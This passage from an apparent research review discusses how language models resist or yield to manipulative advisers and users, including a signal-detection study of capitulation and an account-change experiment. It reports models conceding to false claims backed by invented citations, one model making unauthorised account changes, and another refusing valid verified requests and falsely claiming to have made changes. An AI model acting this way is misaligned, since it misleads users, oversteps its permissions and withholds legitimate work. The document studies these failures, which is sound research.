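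The results depend heavily on τ. After one proposal, trust can only lie between 0.25 and 0.75, so with τ at 0.2 the program always follows the adviser in tasks with a single decision. At that setting, it succeeded on the listing and code tasks every time with helpful advice and never with malicious advice. Raising τ to 0.5 gave a better balance on these tasks, with success rates of 55% to 58% under malicious advice and 93% to 100% under helpful advice. The same setting did badly on the websites, where the models rated even the right next step at only 0.05 on average.

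The harness depends on the accuracy of these ratings. In a puzzle game about pushing boxes, the models were worse at recognising bad moves, and the warning protected them better than the harness did. The harness also gets no feedback on whether its decisions turned out well. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes a system that gets feedback from questions with verified answers and uses it to estimate each adviser's reliability and to decide when a model should consult advisers at all.

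### Telling correction from manipulation

A model that never changes its answers is safe from manipulators, but users can't correct it either. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, therefore tested seven models for both problems. They used only questions that a model had answered the same way four times. A simulated user then pushed for the correct answer if the model was wrong and for an incorrect one if it was right.

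Let H be the share of conversations in which the model gives in to a user who is right, and F the share in which it gives in to a user who is wrong. The researchers calculated two measures from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two situations apart from a general tendency to say yes:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is zero and z(0.84) is about one. A high sensitivity (d′) means the model gives in much more readily to correction than to manipulation. A negative bias (c) means it gives in readily whether the other speaker is right or wrong.

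For example, when the user cited a textbook, GPT-6 Luna gave in to 67% of correct users and 14% of incorrect ones. Its d′ is about 0.43 − (−1.08) = 1.51, and its c is about 0.32. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave in to 93% of correct users and 97% of incorrect ones. Its d′ is about −0.5, and its c is about −1.7. The negative d′ could be due to chance, but the model showed no sign of telling correct users from incorrect ones. If half of all challenges were correct, 83% of GPT-6 Luna's concessions would be to a user who was right, compared with 49% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Comparing only how often each model accepted valid corrections would make DeepSeek-V3.2 look better.

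The two GPT-6 models, Luna and Luna Pro, were best at distinguishing users who were right from users who were wrong under every kind of pressure, with d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. The three Ministral models and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong, so its d′ can't be estimated reliably.

Citations were especially effective at getting models to give in. The user named a textbook without quoting it, and the models could not look it up. The book was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. Compared with plain disagreement, citations made five of the seven models more likely to give in and four worse at telling correction from manipulation. GPT-6 Luna gave in to 4% of incorrect users who merely disagreed, but to 14% of those who cited an invented book. Stronger wording had little effect on most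 models and made the GPT-6 models less likely to give in.

Basta and colleagues also instructed three models to change an answer only if a new check or a specific argument supported the change. This mostly made the models change their answers less often. When users claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna's rate of conceding to incorrect users fell from 7% to 1%, but its rate of conceding to correct users also fell, from 61% to 32%. Only Llama clearly became better at telling correct users from incorrect ones, partly because it had previously given in to almost everyone. Qu and colleagues similarly found that asking models to reflect before settling on an answer made them less likely to change any answer. The warning in *Under the Influence* also had a mixed effect, with a gain of 18 percentage points under malicious advice and a loss of 16 under helpful advice.

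The questions a model gets wrong differ from those it gets right, so d′ may partly reflect differences between the questions. The models might also have recognised some of the real textbooks.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

*Under the Influence* describes every model it tested as highly susceptible to malicious advice, while Basta and colleagues found two that discriminated well. In their second experiment, which had more encouraging results, models acted as customer-support agents who were allowed to change an account's email address only if the system reported that it had verified the user. Five of the seven models, including Llama and DeepSeek-V3.2, never made the change without verification in 960 conversations each, and they accepted at least 98% of verified requests.

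The smallest models did worse. Ministral 3B made unauthorised changes in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after the user claimed authority. Ministral 8B refused half of the verified requests and in another fifth falsely claimed to have made a change.

No model appears in both studies, so newer or better training could explain part of the difference. Differences between the tasks probably matter too. In Basta and colleagues' question experiment, the users gave no arguments and the models had already settled on an answer. In *Under the Influence*, the adviser knew the right choice and wrote a specific argument against it, and the models had to make choices they often got wrong even without advice. A model may keep a settled answer when someone merely insists, but accept a plausible reason for a bad choice when it is unsure.

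The account task was also easier because a message from the system settled whether the request was allowed. The model only had to follow the rule, not judge the user's honesty. Models had no comparable message identifying which listing was a scam. Researchers would need to test the same models on both kinds of task, with arguments and with bare insistence, to find out which difference matters most.

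If the account results carry over, it should be hard to persuade a coding assistant to break a rule against installing packages whose signatures the system hasn't verified. An assistant that must decide for itself whether a package is safe would be more like the models choosing code changes, whose success rate fell from 67% to 41% when the adviser was malicious.
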